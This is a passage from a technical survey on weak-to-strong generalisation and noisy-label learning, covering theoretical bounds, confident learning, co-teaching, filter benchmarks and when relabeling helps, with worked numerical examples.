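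Now suppose the two wrongly labeled reviews are sarcastic and paraphrase only each other. The student can classify these two as positive and the other eight as negative. Its predictions are then consistent across paraphrases and match every label, so they repeat both mistakes.

*Expansion* is the property that the graph had before this change and then lost: every group of wrongly labeled items has many neighbours outside the group. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, measure it with a factor *c*. A small group of items from one class, together with its neighbours in that class, must be at least *c* times as large as the group alone. Two items are neighbours if small alterations, such as cropping a photograph, can turn them into the same input. The student trains to fit the labels and also pays a penalty whenever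 a small alteration changes its answer. Under these assumptions,

student's error ≤ [2/(c − 1)] × labeler's error + [2c/(c − 1)] × μ

where μ is the share of items that a small alteration can push into a different true class. If a labeler is wrong on 10% of each class, *c* is 6 and μ is zero, the student is wrong on at most 4%. With μ at 0.1%, the limit rises to 4.24%.

The theorem requires *c* above 3, since at 3 the student's guaranteed error is no lower than the labeler's. The labeler must also mislabel less than a third of each class. Stronger alterations give each item more neighbours, which raises *c*, but a paraphrase loose enough to change a review's meaning also raises μ.

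The neighbours need not be in the training set, where examples usually lie far apart. Wei, Shen and colleagues used BigGAN, an image generator, as a stand-in for the whole population of pictures. They found that it could generate correctly classified images very close to misclassified ones, while the nearest of 100,000 training images were much further away. The argument therefore relies on the network generalising from the training images to the images between them.

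Lang and colleagues need weaker assumptions. Their student only has to treat most items like most of their neighbours, and their labeler may skip items. They use a different *c*, which measures how well the correctly labeled items of a class connect to the wrongly labeled ones. If a large group makes up a share *s* of the correctly labeled items, its neighbours must include more than *c* × *s* of the wrongly labeled ones. This has to hold only for groups that the student's possible answers could pick out. Let α be the labeler's error in the class, δ the share of labels the student disagrees with, and ρ the share of items on which the student treats neighbours inconsistently. Then, provided δ and ρ are not too large,

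student's error ≤ δ + α(1 − 1.5c) + [2α/(1 − 2α)]ρ

Suppose a labeler is wrong on 10% of a class and a consistent student disagrees with 10% of the labels. Without expansion, the student could disagree only where the labeler was right, which would make it wrong on up to 20% of the items. With *c* at 0.8, the student is wrong on at most 8%.

They tested the theory on film reviews, using a crude rule as the labeler. The rule labeled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurred more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. To find neighbours, they had language models paraphrase the reviews. The student's errors reported below are the worst of five training runs.

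| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion, *c* | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Labeler's error, where it gave a label | 11% | 33% |
| Student's error on the same reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error on skipped reviews | 16% | 29% |

The student corrected the labeler on negative reviews but not on positive ones. A tighter version of the bound had given limits of 5% and 37%, respectively, so it correctly indicated where to expect an improvement. On skipped reviews, the student did much better than guessing in both classes.

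The rule's mistakes were entirely systematic because they depended on two words. The student could correct many of them because those words matter little to the meaning of a text, so a scathing review that contains "incredible" still resembles other scathing reviews. A student given only word counts could have put all its weight on the two words, reproduced the rule exactly and learned nothing about the skipped reviews. Whether a labeler's error is isolated therefore depends on which items the student represents as similar. However, the evidence comes from one rule and one dataset, and Lang and colleagues estimated the least expansion of any group by trial because an exact search for that group is impractical.

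### Better tuning and better features

Some labelers make mistakes because their own training went badly. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a labeler that is trained on noisy measurements by ridge regression and then labels new items for a student. Ridge regression fits a linear model while penalising large coefficients, and if the penalty is too small, the model fits the noise in its training data. The labeler's best penalty equals the variance of the noise times the number of features, divided by the number of examples. With 500 features, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, the best penalty is 0.25.

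For large problems of this kind, they prove that a student trained by the same method cannot beat a labeler whose penalty is at or above the optimum. If the labeler's penalty is too small, the student can beat the labeler by adding a penalty that removes some of the noise the labeler learned. A student with more examples than features can always do this with a small enough penalty. A student with fewer examples than features needs a penalty within a certain range, and in some cases no penalty works. The labeler's developers could also have improved their own model by tuning it properly.

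A student with better features can beat even a well-tuned labeler. Moniri and Hassani model pretraining as a hint about the direction of the true coefficients and penalize the student less in the hinted direction. The benefit grows with the square of the correlation between the hint and the truth, so a correlation of 0.9 gives 81% of the full benefit and a correlation of 0.3 gives only 9%. In their simulations with an optimally tuned labeler, students with strong hints beat the labeler at some penalty settings, but students with weak hints never did.

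Moniri and Hassani also consider a task that combines an easy skill with a hard one. Their example is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which takes vocabulary and grammar (easy to learn, but specific to the language) and logical reasoning (hard to learn, but useful everywhere). The labeler learns only the easy skill, while the student already has the hard one from pretraining. They prove that after one step of training on the labeler's answers, the student has learned some of the easy skill and kept some of the hard one. Much longer training could make it forget the hard skill. The proof shows that the student's features contain both skills, but not that its answers are more accurate than the labeler's.

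### Stopping before the errors arrive

The student can outperform the labeler without pretraining if it is larger and stops training early. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks in which the first layer stays random and training adjusts only the second. The labeler has few units but learns from unlimited true labels, so its small size is its only source of error. The student has many more units, starts with all its trainable weights at zero, and trains only on the labeler's answers.

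A labeler that is a small network of random units cannot express a simple pattern without adding complicated patterns that are not part of the truth. The wide student learns simple patterns faster than complicated ones. After training time *t*, it has learned a share 1 − e^(−λt) of each pattern, where λ is the learning speed for that pattern. If λ is 1 for the true pattern and 0.01 for the labeler's mistakes, then at time 5 the student has learned 99.3% of the true pattern and 4.9% of the mistakes. By time 500, it has also learned 99.3% of the mistakes and has lost almost all of its advantage over the labeler.

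In this setting, how much the student can gain depends on how good the labeler is. Suppose the labeler's error is 0.1, on a scale where a model that always answers zero has an error of 1. Because the labeler is the best fit its units allow, its answers contain the true pattern at 90% of full strength. The missing 10% adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the labeler's error, and unwanted patterns add the other 0.09. A student that drops all the unwanted patterns still has the true one at 90% strength, so its error is 0.01, the square of the labeler's.

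Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student can do little better. Its error is always at least three quarters of the square of the labeler's, and their exact formula gives a higher minimum for poor labelers. The student's error is at least 0.19 when the labeler's is 0.5, and at least 0.65 when the labeler's is 0.9. A similar but somewhat looser limit applies to a chain of students, each trained on the previous one's answers.

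The limit also holds for students with pretrained features, as long as their output layer starts from zero and neither model could fit its own training target better by scaling down its answers. It does not hold for a student that starts from a pretrained output layer, because that student may already do the task better than the labeler.

In simulations with linear networks, the student's error fell roughly as the square of the labeler's (a fitted exponent of 2.03). With ReLU units, a standard type in neural networks, the exponent was 1.85. Medvedev and colleagues could prove an exponent of only 1.49 for ReLU networks. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) raises the proven exponent to 2 for targets with a single level of complexity. Both proofs assume that the networks' random features behave like Gaussian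 variables, and simulations support this assumption.

Oliveira and Paquette show that the gain can be smaller when a target combines simple and complicated parts, because the parts may need different stopping times. Even for a target of one kind, the best stopping time in their analysis depends on the target's complexity and the labeler's error. A developer would have to estimate both, or use trusted labels to decide when to stop.

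### Accuracy and poorly tuned labelers

The limit on squared error does not carry over directly to classification. A student that gives one tenth of the right value on every item has a squared error of 0.81 on the same scale, but if only the sign counts, it is always right. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) analyses a classification task in which the labeler cannot represent the truth and the student has features better suited to it. The student has so many features that it can fit all the labels, including the wrong ones. Its accuracy on new items depends on how much of the true signal survives in its weights relative to the contamination from everything else it fitted. As the conditions change, that accuracy shifts from chance level to nearly perfect.

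In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study when a student's test error can fall faster than its labeler's as the data grow. Test error often falls as a power of the number of examples, a relation known as a scaling law, and the student improves faster if its error has the better exponent. For example, if the labeler's error is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of examples and the student's to the square root, a hundredfold increase in data cuts the labeler's error to 32% of its former value and the student's to 10%. Both models in the study combine random features with a ridge penalty and have limited data.

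If the labeler is optimally tuned, the student cannot improve the exponent. If the labeler is not optimally tuned and most of its error comes from fitting noise, the student can always improve the exponent with the right penalty and size. If most of its error comes from being too rigid, the student can improve the exponent in some cases. In certain settings, the student's error falls at the best possible rate even though the labeler's error does not fall to zero.

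The finding of Wu and colleagues is consistent with the proof by Medvedev and colleagues that the student's error can vanish only if the labeler's does. That proof assumes a labeler that could not improve by scaling down its answers, so it does not apply to one that has absorbed a lot of noise and could improve that way. Like the ridge regression result, the finding of Wu and colleagues mainly concerns labelers whose training left room for improvement.

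### When more labels do not lead to the truth

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion from different assumptions. They describe a language model as a mixture of "concepts", such as a curt persona and a helpful one. They assume that aligning the model with its developers' wishes changes how often it uses each concept, but not the content of its answers when using it. The developer has answers from the base model, which have the right content but mix the concepts in the wrong proportions, and answers from a weak labeler, which have the right proportions but biased content. They judge a training method by whether it is consistent, meaning that enough data would lead it to the true target.

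Training on a combination of the two sources fails this test. In a regression version of the problem, more data provably cannot reduce the error below a limit set by the biases in both sources.

*Refinement* fails too. The developer shows the base model some of the weak labeler's answers as examples and has it write new labels. The model infers from the examples which concept the developer wants, then writes its own answers. This removes the labeler's biased content, but the model sometimes infers the wrong concept. If it infers the helpful persona for 90% of the prompts, about 10% of the new labels are still curt, however many the developer collects. In a variant, the model corrects one weak answer at a time. The weight it places on a wrong concept then falls steeply as the concepts become easier to tell apart. But if the labeler's bias makes its answers unlike those the base model would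 give under the right concept, the refined labels can remain badly biased.

Somerstep and colleagues also construct a method that passes their test. It sorts the base model's answers into concepts, matches each one to the most similar group of weak answers, and then combines the weak labeler's proportions with the base model's content. This works only if the concepts can be separated in the data and the labeler's bias is small enough for correct matching. They call the procedure idealised and say it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

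A small experiment used four weaker models to teach GPT-4o-mini a persona. Training directly on the weaker models' answers made GPT-4o-mini less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona incompletely, while a simple version of the paper's own method did well on both.

A student can still surpass its labeler despite these results. In the straight-line example, the student's risk is 9 and the labeler's is 25, but the method is not consistent because the slope stays wrong however many labels the student sees.

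The two camps make different assumptions about where the labeler's errors lie. In the optimistic theories, the student does not reproduce much of the error because it lies outside what the student can represent, among correctly labeled neighbours, or in patterns that the student learns slowly or penalises. In the framework of Somerstep and colleagues, the bias changes the content of a concept, and the student can represent the biased content as easily as the true content, so nothing in the training favours the truth. For example, nothing stops a student from learning a labeler's habit of taking sarcasm literally.

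### From simple models to language models

Linear and random-feature models resemble some ways of training a language model. Developers sometimes freeze a pretrained network and train only its last layer, which gives the convex set of possible students that Charikar and colleagues require. Moniri and Hassani also cite evidence that fine-tuning a large model often leaves its features almost unchanged. But they note that Burns and colleagues obtained substantially larger gains by updating the whole network than by training only the last layer, so the linear theories leave out part of what happens when the whole network is updated, which is the case of most interest. Charikar and colleagues' experiments suggest that the link between misfit and gain holds at least roughly for non-convex sets too.

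Prior knowledge is a larger difference. Medvedev and colleagues study students that have none before training, and prove that size and early stopping are enough for such students to surpass a labeler. A language model usually starts with some ability at the task, and their limit on the gain excludes students that start from a useful pretrained answer. A developer therefore cannot use this limit to predict how much a language model could gain. The proof that size can be enough also does not show that size explains the gains seen in practice.

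The theories are more useful for deciding what to measure. They imply that a student's advantage can shrink with longer training, and that a student should correct a labeler's mistake more often when similar items are labeled correctly. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular language model can represent its labeler's mistakes and how many of them it copies.

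## How do filters find wrong labels?

When ordinary training does not favour correct labels over the labeler's mistakes, a developer can try to filter the mistakes out of the training data. Filters have no access to the true labels, so they discard some correct labels and miss some wrong ones.

Suppose 75% of a labeler's labels are right, and a filter removes 80% of the wrong labels along with 10% of the right ones. Of every 100 labels, 67.5 right ones and 5 wrong ones remain. The filter has kept 72.5% of the data, and its *purity*, the share of correct labels among those it keeps, is 67.5/72.5, or 93%. For a noise rate ε and a filter that removes a share *d* of the wrong labels and a share *f* of the right ones,

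purity = (1 − ε)(1 − f) / [(1 − ε)(1 − f) + ε(1 − d)]

The square law described earlier quantifies this trade for random errors on a two-class task. A thousand labels with a 25% noise rate are worth about 250 clean ones. The 725 labels left after filtering would be worth about 540 if the remaining errors were still random. They usually aren't random, because a filter mostly misses the mistakes that its own model also makes.

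The same filter helps much less when the labels are already good. At a noise rate of 5%, it removes 4 wrong labels and 9.5 right ones from every 100, so 70% of the labels it discards are correct. Purity rises from 95% to 98.8%, but the dataset shrinks by 13.5%.

Most filters are more likely to discard correct labels on rare and difficult items, because they remove labels that disagree with a model's predictions, and models predict worst on those items. If a dataset has 50 correct labels for a rare class and the filter drops 30 of them, that class loses 60% of its correct labels, even if the loss across all classes is only 10%. The student may then do badly on the rare class with little effect on its average accuracy.

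### Confident learning

A filter can find suspect labels by comparing each label with the prediction of a model that did not train on it. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) develops this idea into a procedure that works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

The developer first splits the data into four parts, trains a model on three of them and uses it to predict the labels of the fourth. Repeating this for each part gives every item a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. Each item is held out in this way because a model trained on it could have memorised its label, right or wrong.

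The threshold for each class is then the average probability that the model gives that class among the items labeled as that class. An item counts as a confident member of a class if its probability for the class reaches the threshold. An item that reaches several thresholds counts only towards the most probable of those classes, and one that reaches none counts towards no class.

In the invented example below, the threshold for "cat" is the average of 0.90, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.10, which is 0.55. The threshold for "dog" is 0.75.

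| Item | Label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Confident class | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | cat | keep |
| B | cat | 0.80 | 0.20 | cat | keep |
| C | cat | 0.40 | 0.60 | none | keep |
| D | cat | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog | remove |
| E | dog | 0.05 | 0.95 | dog | keep |
| F | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog | keep |
| G | dog | 0.15 | 0.85 | dog | keep |
| H | dog | 0.70 | 0.30 | cat | remove |

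Item C shows why the thresholds matter. A filter that simply removed every label other than the most probable class would remove this one. The thresholds keep it because this model tends to give "dog" high probabilities, and 0.60 is low by comparison.

The next step is to count the items by label and confident class in a table called the *confident joint*. Of the three counted items labeled "cat", two have the confident class cat and one has dog. Of the four labeled "dog", three have the confident class dog and one has cat. Item C is missing from the count, so the method scales the counts for the "cat" label up to total four instead of three. It then estimates that 2.67 of the items labeled "cat" are true cats and 1.33 are true dogs. Across both labels, it estimates 3.67 true cats and 4.33 true dogs.

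The developer removes D and H and trains a new model on the other six items, with weights that make up for the classes losing different shares of their items. An estimated 2.67 of the 3.67 true cats had the right label, so each remaining cat gets a weight of 3.67/2.67, or about 1.38. Each remaining dog gets 4.33/3, or about 1.44. A variant called pruning by noise rate uses the table only to estimate the number of errors for each pair of classes. It then removes that many labels, starting with those for which the model most strongly favours the other class.

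These estimates assume class-conditional noise. Under that assumption, Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones if the model's probabilities match the true flip rates, each class receives its own label more often than any other label, and no other class is as likely to receive that label.

A second theorem holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong for every item, as long as each probability stays on the correct side of its class's threshold and no item reaches more than one threshold. Suppose a dog is labeled "fox", and the thresholds are 0.8 for dog and 0.6 for fox. The method finds the error if the model gives "dog" at least 0.8, whether the ideal value is 0.85 or 0.95. This condition is still demanding because the model must already separate the true classes quite well, which a model that has learned a labeler's systematic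 error does not do.

### What confident learning achieves

Northcutt and colleagues tested confident learning on CIFAR-10 after flipping labels at random, with some confusions more common than others. When 80% of the labels were right, plain training produced a student with 78.4% accuracy, and confident learning produced one with 91.1%. With 60% of the labels right, the accuracies were 60.2% and 86.7%, and with 30% right, they were 27.0% and 32.4%. Plain training gave almost no advantage over the labels at any of these noise rates, while confident learning gave a large one at the two lower rates.

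At the 20% noise rate, the filter caught 86% of the wrong labels, and 67% of the labels it removed were wrong. These figures imply that the filter kept about 74% of the data, and that about 96% of the remaining labels were correct.

ImageNet has no complete set of verified labels, so the researchers inspected a random sample of 500 flagged photographs. They found a real problem in 58%, such as a wrong label, several objects in one picture or overlapping classes. The most common confusion involved 645 photographs labeled "projectile" that the method assigned to "missile", which is a kind of projectile. Removing flagged photographs, up to about 10% of the training set, improved accuracy moderately, and it worked better than removing random photographs in nearly all the experiments.

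Their results on Amazon product reviews are harder to interpret. A simple classifier predicted each review's star rating from its text. The filter removed about 246,000 of a million reviews, and accuracy after 20 passes through the data was 89.8%, compared with 86.3% without the filter. But the researchers estimated that fewer than 4% of the ratings were wrong. If so, more than 80% of the removed ratings were correct, and much of the gain must have come from something other than removing errors, perhaps from dropping ambiguous reviews or from the new class weights.

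The filter removed some sarcastic reviews whose ratings were correct. For example, it flagged the low rating on a review that read "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b." The classifier averaged the meanings of words and short phrases, so it treated the review as praise.

Confident learning also does worse when errors fall between similar classes. Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification*, generated such errors by using a trained network to measure which classes were most alike. They then filtered the labels with pruning by noise rate. Tiny-ImageNet, one of their datasets, has 200 classes and 100,000 training images. All figures below are percentages.

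| Dataset | Labels that are right | Removed labels that were wrong | Student's accuracy, no filter | Student's accuracy, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95 | 34 | 89.2 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 | 48 | 76.6 | 86.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 95 | 14 | 69.6 | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 | 38 | 58.6 | 63.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 95 | 13 | 59.8 | 56.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 80 | 41 | 60.2 | 54.0 |

The filtered student is more accurate than its labels only on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise. On Tiny-ImageNet with 5% noise, the filter removed 31,669 labels, about a third of the data, including about 4,100 of the 5,000 wrong ones. Noise hardly affected plain training on that dataset, so removing wrong labels could help only a little.

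Jakubik and colleagues improved the filter by taking into account the model's uncertainty, which they measured by repeating predictions with random parts of the network switched off. On CIFAR-10 with 5% noise, the share of removed labels that were wrong rose from 34% to 56% with one such filter. But on Tiny-ImageNet, every filter they tried produced a less accurate student than using no filter.

### Correct labels usually come first

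A filter can also work during training, because neural networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones. Thousands of correctly labeled truck images reinforce one another, so the network soon recognizes most trucks, including some labeled "frog". Learning to reproduce the label "frog" for one particular truck usually takes longer, because the network has to pick up details peculiar to that image.

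*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) reports that networks first predicted the true class even for many mislabeled examples, and later memorized the wrong labels. The paper proves that the same happens in simple linear models, so it does not depend on having many layers. *A Theoretical Analysis of Learning with Noisily Labeled Data* (2021) also finds that models learn the correctly labeled data first, and that test accuracy does not fall afterwards if the share of wrong labels is not too large.

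In the early phase of training, a high loss is a sign of a wrong label. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the label. If a network gives a picture of a truck a 90% chance of being a truck and a 1% chance of being a frog, the loss is 0.1 for the label "truck" and 4.6 for "frog". The *small-loss rule* keeps the examples with the lowest losses. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes the rule as widely adopted.

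However, networks can memorise wrong labels before they fit the correct ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found this in small networks that learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, from partly wrong answers. The researchers computed each update from the whole dataset instead of a small batch. They saw the same order in a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. The paper's explanation is that a wrong label can affect early updates more strongly than a correct one. A small-loss filter would then keep the wrong examples. The finding shows that the order depends on how the network is trained, but most training uses small batches, so it does not show that small-loss filters usually fail.

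### Co-teaching

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, built a training method on the small-loss rule. It uses two networks, here called A and B, and works as follows:

1. Create A and B with the same design but different random starting weights.
2. Shuffle the training data and take a small batch, which had 128 images in the experiments.
3. Compute each network's loss on every image in the batch, and for each network select the share *R* of images with the smallest losses.
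4. Update A on the images selected with B's losses, and update B on the images selected with A's losses.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other batches.
6. Lower *R* after the full pass through the data, and return to step 2.

The exchange in step 4 is meant to stop a network from reinforcing its own mistakes. If a single network begins to fit a wrong label, its loss on that label falls, so it selects the label again and fits it more closely. A second network with different starting weights makes partly different mistakes and may give the same label a high loss. Han and colleagues compare this to students checking each other's exam papers.

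After *T* passes through the data, the share of images to keep is

R = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1)

where τ is the final share to drop, which the researchers set equal to the noise rate. With a 45% noise rate, the networks keep 95.5% of each batch after one pass, 77.5% after five and 55% from the tenth pass onwards. Dropping few images at first is reasonable, because the losses of an untrained network carry little information about the labels and the network has not yet memorised the wrong ones.

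The co-teaching experiments used the true noise rate to set τ, the share of examples dropped. A developer would normally have to estimate that rate. Accuracy depends heavily on τ. On handwritten digits with a 45% noise rate, accuracy was 66.7% when τ was half the noise rate, 87.6% when they were equal, 97.9% when τ was 1.25 times the noise rate, and 69.5% at 1.5 times. Dropping somewhat more than the noise rate was best, but these accuracies were measured on test data, so a developer would need another way to choose τ.

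A fixed drop rate also does not adjust to differences between batches. At a 45% noise rate, a batch of 128 images contains about 58 wrong labels on average, but by chance the number ranges from about 47 to 69 in most batches. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* lists the preset drop rate as a limitation of such methods. Some alternatives select from the whole training set instead, but they usually have to evaluate every example before each pass, which takes a lot of computation for large datasets.

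### Co-teaching compared with the labels

The table below adds the accuracy of the labels to Han and colleagues' comparison of training methods. In *symmetric* noise, the errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. In *pair flipping*, all of a class's errors go to one other class; for example, every mislabeled 3 becomes a 4. The loss correction is the forward correction described earlier, with an estimated transition matrix. All figures are percentages.

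| Dataset and noise | Labels that are right | Plain training | Loss correction | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pair flipping | 55 | 56.5 | 0.2 | 87.6 |
| MNIST, symmetric | 50 | 66.1 | 79.6 | 91.3 |
| MNIST, symmetric | 80 | 94.1 | 98.8 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10, pair flipping | 55 | 49.5 | 6.6 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 50 | 48.9 | 59.8 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 80 | 76.3 | 84.6 | 82.3 |
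| CIFAR-100, pair flipping | 55 | 32.0 | 1.6 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 50 | 25.2 | 41.0 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 80 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 54.2 |

On MNIST, models trained with co-teaching were much more accurate than the labels at every noise rate, while plain training on pair-flipped labels produced models that were barely more accurate. On CIFAR-10, co-teaching produced models more accurate than the labels in all three settings, though by only two points when 80% of the labels were right, while plain training produced less accurate models in all three.

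Loss correction was the best of these methods on all three datasets at 20% symmetric noise. It uses all the data, whereas co-teaching drops a fifth of every batch. But it depends on a good estimate of the transition matrix. With pair flipping, it did worse than guessing on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and hardly better on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy on MNIST was only 0.2%, which suggests that the right class and the class that received the errors were swapped in the estimated matrix.

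No method in the comparison was more accurate than its labeler on CIFAR-100. Probably no filter could have surpassed the 80% labeler, since Wei and colleagues reached only 76.7% by plain training on true labels with a larger network. The other two labelers were well below 76.7%, but co-teaching still fell short of them by 9 and 20 points. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, and co-teaching drops about half of each batch at these noise rates.

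Co-teaching's advantage also looks larger in the table than it would against plain training stopped at the right time, because the figures are averages over the last ten of 200 passes. On MNIST, plain training first reached a very high accuracy, which then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels.

### When wrong labels have a small loss

In all of these tests, a computer chose at random which images of a class received wrong labels. Very similar images therefore did not consistently share the same mistake, so the wrong labels stood out in a way that systematic errors don't.

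Suppose a worker labels every sarcastic review as positive. Because these labels all agree, the student learns early that sarcastic reviews are positive. If it gives one of them a 95% chance of being positive, the wrong label has a loss of only 0.05. If a more careful worker has labeled a few sarcastic reviews correctly, and the student makes the same prediction for them, the correct labels have a loss of 3.0 and a small-loss filter removes them. The remaining labels are more consistent than before but less accurate.

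When sarcastic reviews share the same wrong label, exchanging selections between two networks doesn't help, because both networks learn the same pattern. Confident learning also fails. It predicts each review's label with a model that wasn't trained on that review, so the model can't have memorised the label. But the model was trained on other sarcastic reviews with the same wrong label, so it confidently predicts that label again.

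Class imbalance can cause a similar problem. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) examined why co-teaching did badly on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, when 20% of the labels were wrong in a way that depended on the image. In the largest class, correct labels usually had much lower losses than wrong ones. In smaller classes, some correct labels had higher losses than wrong ones, and in two of those classes correct labels had higher losses than most wrong ones. A filter that keeps low-loss examples therefore removes correctly labeled examples of rare conditions and keeps mislabeled ones.

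### Tests on human labels

Human errors are partly random and partly systematic. To separate the two, Wei and colleagues made a synthetic counterpart of each set of their workers' labels, with the same transition matrix but with the errors placed at random among the images of each class. On CIFAR-10, plain training was about 6 points more accurate with synthetic errors than with human ones when each image had one worker's label, and 9 points more accurate for the worst labels. For Co-teaching+, a later version of co-teaching, the gaps were 0.9 and 2.6 points. On CIFAR-100, it made little difference to either method whether the errors were human or synthetic. Networks also memorised human errors more easily than synthetic ones, which Wei and colleagues attribute to workers making mistakes on misleading images.

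Co-teaching itself surpassed the workers in each of these comparisons, though sometimes only just.

| Source of the labels | Labels that are right | Co-teaching | Co-teaching on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, vote of three workers | 90.97% | 91.20% | 93.35% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker per image | 82.77% | 90.33% | 93.35% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of three labels | 59.79% | 83.83% | 93.35% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker per image | 59.80% | 60.37% | 73.46% |

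With the last column as the ceiling, filtering recovered 0.71 of the performance gap for one worker per image on CIFAR-10, but only 0.04 on CIFAR-100, the harder task.

Student accuracy depends on both the quality of the filter and everything else that happens in training. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) tested the filters on their own. Each filter had to flag as many labels as were actually wrong, and they measured the share of wrong labels it missed. Because the number of flags equals the number of errors, each missed error means one correct label is flagged, so a filter that misses 30% of the errors is wrong about 30% of the labels it flags.

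The table compares three methods: the loss at the end of training, pruning by noise rate, and a new combination that did well across the benchmark. The new method averages the network's probabilities over all passes through the data, then compares the average for the labeled class with the highest average among the other classes. Clothing1M and Food-101N contain web photographs of clothes and food, respectively, and their labels are often wrong.

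| Dataset and errors | Labels that are wrong | Missed by small loss | Missed by confident learning | Missed by averaged margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 20% | 9% | 15% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, pair flipping | 20% | 13% | 24% | 6% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 20% | 13% | 38% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100, pair flipping | 20% | 49% | 38% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, vote of three workers | 9% | 34% | 42% | 23% |
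| CIFAR-10, worst of three labels | 40% | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| Clothing1M | 38% | 32% | 38% | 28% |
| Food-101N | 19% | 44% | 60% | 35% |

The small-loss filter missed 9% of the symmetric errors on CIFAR-10 but 34% of the errors that survived a vote of three workers. A vote removes most mistakes that only one worker made. The remaining errors are mostly on images that at least two workers mislabeled, and the network probably tends to misclassify the same images.

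On Clothing1M, even the averaged margin would leave many errors. Removing all the flagged photographs would discard 38% of the data and lower the share of wrong labels from 38% to about 18%. A student may then cancel some of the remaining errors in training.

Pickler and colleagues also found that out-of-sample predictions, which confident learning normally uses, often do not help. Networks trained on all the data usually gave better rankings if training stopped before they memorised many wrong labels. Two possible reasons are that each cross-validation model trains on less data, and that the models differ in confidence, which makes their scores hard to compare.

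A few trusted labels did not improve the best method much. On the CIFAR-10 votes, Pickler and colleagues used trusted labels for 5% of the training set to choose which passes to average over. This lowered the share of errors missed from 23.3% to 22.3%.

At high noise rates, co-teaching can do worse than training without a filter. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) tests methods on labeling errors that arise from corrupted images. At low and medium noise rates, the results resembled those on an existing type of image-dependent noise. At high noise rates, co-teaching performed poorly, while training without a filter remained relatively stable. The same happened after the researchers removed images that were ambiguous before the corruption, so they attribute the failure to the structure of the errors.

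Developers need to check a filter on their own data. Inspecting flagged examples, as Northcutt and colleagues did for ImageNet, shows how many of the removed labels were wrong, but not how many wrong labels remain. To estimate the share of kept labels that are correct, developers have to verify a random sample of them. If 93% of 400 sampled labels are correct, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. Rare classes need their own samples, because a random sample of 400 may contain only a few of their labels.

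## When does relabeling help, and when does it entrench mistakes?

Instead of dropping a suspect label, a developer can replace it with a model's own prediction. On a two-way question, such as whether a review is positive or negative, exactly one side is right whenever the model and the labeler disagree. Relabeling every dispute therefore improves the labels only if the model wins more than half of them. If the two disagree on a share *D* of the items and the model is right on a share *w* of those,

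change in label accuracy = D(2w − 1)

Suppose the model and the labeler disagree on 20 of every 100 items in a two-class task. If the model is right on 65% of the disputed items, relabeling corrects 13 labels and spoils 7, so label accuracy rises by 6 percentage points. If the model is right on 45% of them, relabeling corrects 9 labels and spoils 11, so accuracy falls by 2 points. With more than two classes, both can be wrong on the same item, so relabeling can help even when the model is right on less than half of the disputed items, as long as it is right more often than the labeler.

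If the developer replaces every label the model disagrees with, the new labels are the model's predictions. This helps only if the model is already more accurate than the labeler on the training items. A less accurate model can still help if the developer replaces only the labels where the model is most likely to be right and the labeler wrong, such as disagreements where the model is most confident.

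Dropping the disputes demands less of the model. The table continues the example with a labeler who is right on 75% of the items.

| | Model wins 65% of disputes | Model wins 45% of disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the labels alone | 75% of 100 labels right | 75% of 100 labels right |
| Relabel the disputes | 81% of 100 labels right | 73% of 100 labels right |
| Drop the disputes | 85% of 80 labels right | 80% of 80 labels right |

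Here, dropping the disputed items raises purity as long as the model is right on more than 25% of them. By the square law for random errors, relabeling them makes better use of the data only if the model is right on more than about two thirds. That calculation overstates the benefit of dropping because it ignores the loss of hard items.

### One round of retraining

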